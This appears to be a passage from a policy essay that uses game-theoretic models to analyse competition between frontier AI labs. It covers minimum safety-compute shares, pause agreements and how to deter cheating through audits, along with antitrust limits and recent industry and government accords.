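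At 70%, a lab does better with a low share whatever its rival does (0.42 against 0.40 if the rival chooses a high share, 0.25 against 0.18 if it chooses a low one). Both labs therefore end up with 0.25 when they could have had 0.40. Assurances don't help, because a lab that fully trusted its rival would still gain by cheating. If the prize is worth $100 billion, an expected penalty above $2 billion makes a high share the better choice when the rival also chooses one, though the labs still have to trust each other. Above $7 billion, a high share is better even if the rival cheats. If auditors catch only half of violations, the penalty imposed has to be twice these amounts.

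The labs' problem changes from trust to temptation when a lone low spender gets more than two thirds of the prize.

### When firms would slow down by themselves

In the example, each lab chooses once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can respond to each other by changing their speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or society's preparedness, rises at a fixed fraction $g$ of full speed. A disaster can end both firms' profits, but only once either firm's models exceed the threshold. At full speed, a firm's progress raises its own profits at a rate $\alpha$ and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate $\beta$.

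The results are easiest to follow if the danger above the threshold is a constant $\lambda$ a year. Two firms that race see their profits grow at $\alpha-\beta$ but face the danger. Two that keep pace with the threshold see profits grow at only $g(\alpha-\beta)$, in safety. Both therefore prefer the slower pace if

$$\lambda\ge(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$$

A firm whose rival always races compares the danger with the growth of its own profits alone, and keeps racing as long as

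$$\lambda\le(1-g)\alpha$$

Suppose $\alpha$ is 30% a year, $\beta$ is 15%, and safety advances at half of full speed. The firms can't sustain a slower pace if the danger is below 7.5% a year, because each would earn more by racing. Between 7.5% and 15%, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do, as in the 60% version of the two-lab example. Above 15%, permanent racing is no longer stable, since a firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival didn't.

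The two firms in the model care only about their profits. At a danger of 5% a year they would race, although the public might well want them to stop. The model also assumes that both firms know how dangerous their AI systems are, whereas the heads of real labs disagree about this.

In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh construct, a firm that is behind races until it catches up, while the leader waits if the danger makes waiting worthwhile. It would therefore be hard to persuade the lab in second place to accept a voluntary agreement that froze the present ranking.

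Secrecy makes restraint harder. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that can see a rival's progress only when it deploys a model, some time after building it. A firm can then race in secret and keep the lead it gains even if its rival responds. With the numbers above and a discount rate of 20% a year, their formula implies that restraint can survive a lag of almost three years if the danger is 10% a year, but only about six and a half months if it is 8%. Embedded evaluators could shorten the lag by reporting on internal models, so even a lab that cares only about profit has a reason to admit them.

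This model doesn't let firms choose how much safety research to do, so it can't show whether they would keep to a minimum safety share. It does show that a minimum could let firms agree to slow down at lower levels of danger. If more safety research raised $g$ from 0.5 to 0.7, the two limits would fall from 7.5% and 15% to 4.5% and 9%.

### Why a pause gets harder to keep

Detecting a violation helps only if there is still time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines this for two countries that pause capability research but continue safety research. The follower, which is six months behind, would need 12 months to secretly reach the leader's frozen position, because most of its progress comes from copying the leader and slows as less remains to copy.

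Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret program moves faster the later it starts. The follower needs 8.6 months to catch up if it starts one year into the pause, and 5.7 months if it starts two years in. A later start leaves the leader less time to find the program and restart its own, even though the visible gap between the countries hasn't changed.

Each country's payoff is 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it advances without an answer, 1.0 if both race and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. A country that cheats and is caught in time ends up in the race. Inspectors can deter cheating with only a 32% chance of catching it in time, since

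$$0.68\times3.2+0.32\times1.0\approx2.5$$

As the time to respond shrinks, the countries have to inspect more thoroughly to keep that 32% chance. Eventually the burden of inspections exceeds the 1.5 that each country gains by cooperating, and the agreement is no longer worth having.

| Assumption | Agreement is worth keeping until |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
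| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never starts |
| The leader needs two months to restart | Month 10.9 |
| The follower must match the leader's safety research | Month 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | It never starts |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | Month 12.4 |

Matched safety research makes the agreement last longer because it makes compliance safer, so both sides have more to lose if the agreement fails. Matched research is the closest thing in the model to a common safety share, and this result supports including such a share in an agreement to pause.

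The dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration. When Gan instead uses the risks from the takeoff model, in which a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, the agreement works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, the leader would rather let the follower win than restart such a dangerous race, so its threat to respond to cheating isn't credible. Greater danger therefore makes firms more careful in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but can leave cheating unpunished in Gan's.

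### Cheating on a shared floor

American labs are much closer to equals than the leader and follower in Gan's model, which suggests that a pause between them would be harder to sustain. A common compute floor would be easier to sustain in one respect, because compliant labs continue some capability research and speed up as their chips multiply, just as a cheater does. By Gan's equations, a given period of cheating under a floor produces the same head start in months whenever it begins.

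Suppose two equal labs agree to the split in the AI Futures Project's example, with 5% of compute for capability research and 25% for safety, but one secretly moves all of its safety compute to capability research. The table combines the resulting head start with Gan's formula for how head starts affect the prize, and with the 80% survival rate from the two-lab example.

| Time until discovery | Head start | Cheater's part of the prize | Penalty that cancels the gain |
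|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.4 months | 53% | 2% of the prize |
| 3 months | 3.6 months | 57% | 5% |
| 12 months | 9.4 months | 67% | 14% |

The penalties are upper limits, because they ignore the danger that cheating adds for the cheater. They also assume that auditors always discover the cheating and that Gan's value for a head start is right. Still, the table suggests that annual audits of the kind Illinois will require are too infrequent to deter cheating. A lab that expected monthly audits would have little to gain from it.

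A minimum share for safety alone might not slow anyone down. In Gan's model of three competing labs, a rule that reserves 25% of compute for safety leads the labs to raise capability research from 50% to 75% and leave nothing for customers. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%, but it would fall further if the labs didn't speed up. Real labs wouldn't abandon their customers, because customers pay them, which the model leaves out. But they could still get some of the compute for safety by cutting what customers receive and keep racing, so a common rule has to limit capability research as well.

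### Equal percentages, unequal labs

By Epoch AI's estimates, ten percent of all compute at the end of 2025 was equivalent to about 174,000 H100 chips for OpenAI and 119,000 for Anthropic. A startup with 20,000 chips would have to set aside 2,000, perhaps too few for a single experiment on a frontier-sized model. If the aim is to produce knowledge, those chips might do more good pooled with other labs' chips.

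A minimum set as a percentage spreads delay more fairly among labs than a fixed amount, because in Gan's equations the delay depends on the proportion of its research compute a lab gives up, not on the lab's size. But labs divide their compute differently, so giving up the same share of total compute delays some more than others. If two labs would each otherwise finish the takeoff period in 18 months, giving up ten percentage points of total compute delays one that began with 65% in capability research by 0.9 months and one that began with 30% by 2.3 months. A rule based on research compute would treat the two more equally, though a lab could then reduce its obligation by relabeling research compute as compute for serving customers.

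Regulators often exempt small companies, but exempting small labs from the minimum share could be risky. A small lab that kept all its compute in capability research would gain on the others, so the exemption could end when a lab's models come within, say, six months of the frontier. A large company could also split its work among several affiliates that each fell below the size limit. Counting all the compute a parent company owns or rents would prevent this.

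Open models are harder to cover because, even if the developer meets a safety share on its own chips, other people run and retrain the model on chips the rule doesn't cover. A requirement to use 70% of compute for customers also makes little sense for a developer whose users mostly get the model from someone else. Exempting open-model developers would let them close their present four-month gap while closed labs slowed down. A minimum share of research compute could apply to them as easily as to closed labs, but it wouldn't cover outsiders' improvements after release.

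### Conditional pledges, pools and trading

A lab could promise to give safety 15% of its research compute once every lab near the frontier had made the same promise. It would then never be the only careful lab, as it fears in the 60% version of the example. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett apply a similar idea to dangerous capabilities, using evaluations to determine when developers pause. The AI Futures Project suggests a comparable arrangement between countries, in which the US would tighten its risk limit if China regulated its own companies and relax it if China sped up.

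Conditional pledges are less useful in the 70% version, where each lab would like to join and then cheat. A pledge that releases every lab at the first violation could also end all the safety shares at once if auditors wrongly report that one lab has fallen to 12%. It would be safer to let the other labs lower their shares by the same amount until the auditors settle the dispute.

Labs could instead contribute compute to shared safety projects, which they could organize through an existing industry nonprofit, the Frontier Model Forum. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) lists its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The forum supports independent research through an AI Safety Fund and lets members share information about risks, although few details of that sharing are public. OpenAI and Anthropic have also tested each other's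 models in a pilot exercise.

A shared project makes compliance much easier to check. The project's staff know how many chip-hours each lab has delivered, and nobody has to decide whether a lab's private experiments were really about safety. But labs would be as reluctant to share their production systems with the project as to publish them, so each would still have to study its own frontier models.

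Labs could also trade their obligations, as power companies trade permits to pollute. Suppose two labs each owe 10 units of safety compute, but one has good uses for 15 and the other for only 5. The second lab could pay the first to take on the 5 units it can't use well. The total stays at 20, and none of it goes to filler experiments. The price would also show what labs think a unit of compute is worth in other uses, which outsiders can now only guess.

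However, a ton of carbon dioxide does the same harm whoever emits it, while safety research on one lab's model may not help another's. A lab that paid others to do all its required research could release a model that nobody had studied properly. Buyers would also look for the cheapest research that met the requirement. Trading would therefore work best if every lab had to do a minimum amount of research on its own models and could trade only published research beyond that.

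### Would an agreement be legal?

Antitrust law makes competitors wary of all these arrangements. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts almost automatically condemn agreements to fix prices or restrict output, but they weigh the benefits of most other agreements against the harm to competition.

A good purpose is a weak defense when competitors are accused of breaking antitrust law by agreeing not to compete. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was harmful and left any exceptions to Congress. Agreements about technology can also be illegal. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million after they and Daimler had agreed not to compete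 on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

The source of the safety compute could therefore matter legally. If labs agreed to take it from customers, the agreement would restrict output and probably raise prices. If they agreed to take it from capability research, they would be limiting competition to build better products. An agreement that set only a minimum amount of safety research and let each lab decide what to give up would be easier to defend. Judging by Gan's model, though, it would also do less to slow the race.

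Shared research carries less antitrust risk. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires US courts to weigh the benefits of joint research ventures, and it limits the damages that members of a registered venture can owe. Labs could reduce the risk further by reporting compute figures to an independent auditor rather than to one another. They may also lobby together for a law that sets the minimum, and complying with it would be much safer than making a private agreement.

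Some critics suspect that such a law would benefit the large labs. Fudenberg and Koh note warnings that government intervention could mainly protect incumbents and their profits. Those critics would have a good argument if the floor froze the ranking of labs, or if only large companies could afford to document their compliance.

### What labs and governments have agreed to

In a July 2026 open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", lab employees asked the US government to support an international effort to make a slowdown possible. The letter had 1,386 signatures by mid-September. It doesn't propose a date or speed for the slowdown, or a share of labor or compute for safety.

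In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing embedded evaluators, coordination among labs on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. The evaluator proposal is the only one of the three that a lab can carry out without waiting for a rival, and the only one that has led to much action so far, at Anthropic and OpenAI.

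On September 29, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan describes it as a commitment to four layers of safety controls and audits, with no penalties and no limit on how fast labs develop. It also doesn't require labs to devote any compute to safety. Gan argues that it won't slow the race, because each lab still gains as much as before by speeding up. The audits might still reduce risk and give labs some practice at being checked under common rules.

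Earlier joint commitments have a similar gap. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) lists their subjects as safety assessments, capability thresholds, release decisions and risk mitigation. A lab could honor its commitments on all four and still give safety research 1% of its compute.

Axios reported in September that the American and Chinese governments had agreed to hold a "super intelligence" dialogue. The US also announced a channel for reporting AI incidents, with another exchange due by November. Neither arrangement limits compute, but a working incident channel could help with the assurance problem because each side could ask about a suspicious event before responding to it.

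An American minimum share could still be worthwhile if China doesn't join. Gan tests the AI Futures Project's example with China, the follower, racing at full speed. The US keeps its lead because slowing down also gives China less to copy. The chance of a catastrophe anywhere falls from 80% to 41% if the danger ends when the first country completes the takeoff. If China's own takeoff remains dangerous after that, the chance falls only from 99% to 86%, so most of the remaining risk depends on what China does.

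Proposals that include China go well beyond a safety share. The AI Futures Project's Plan A has the US and China pause from 2035 to 2040, more than three times as long as Gan's baseline agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the two countries ban training runs above $10^{24}$ operations and restrict research on better algorithms. Inspectors would monitor any site with chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into a pause by the US alone, and that someone else would catch up perhaps two years into a pause by both countries. They acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist yet.
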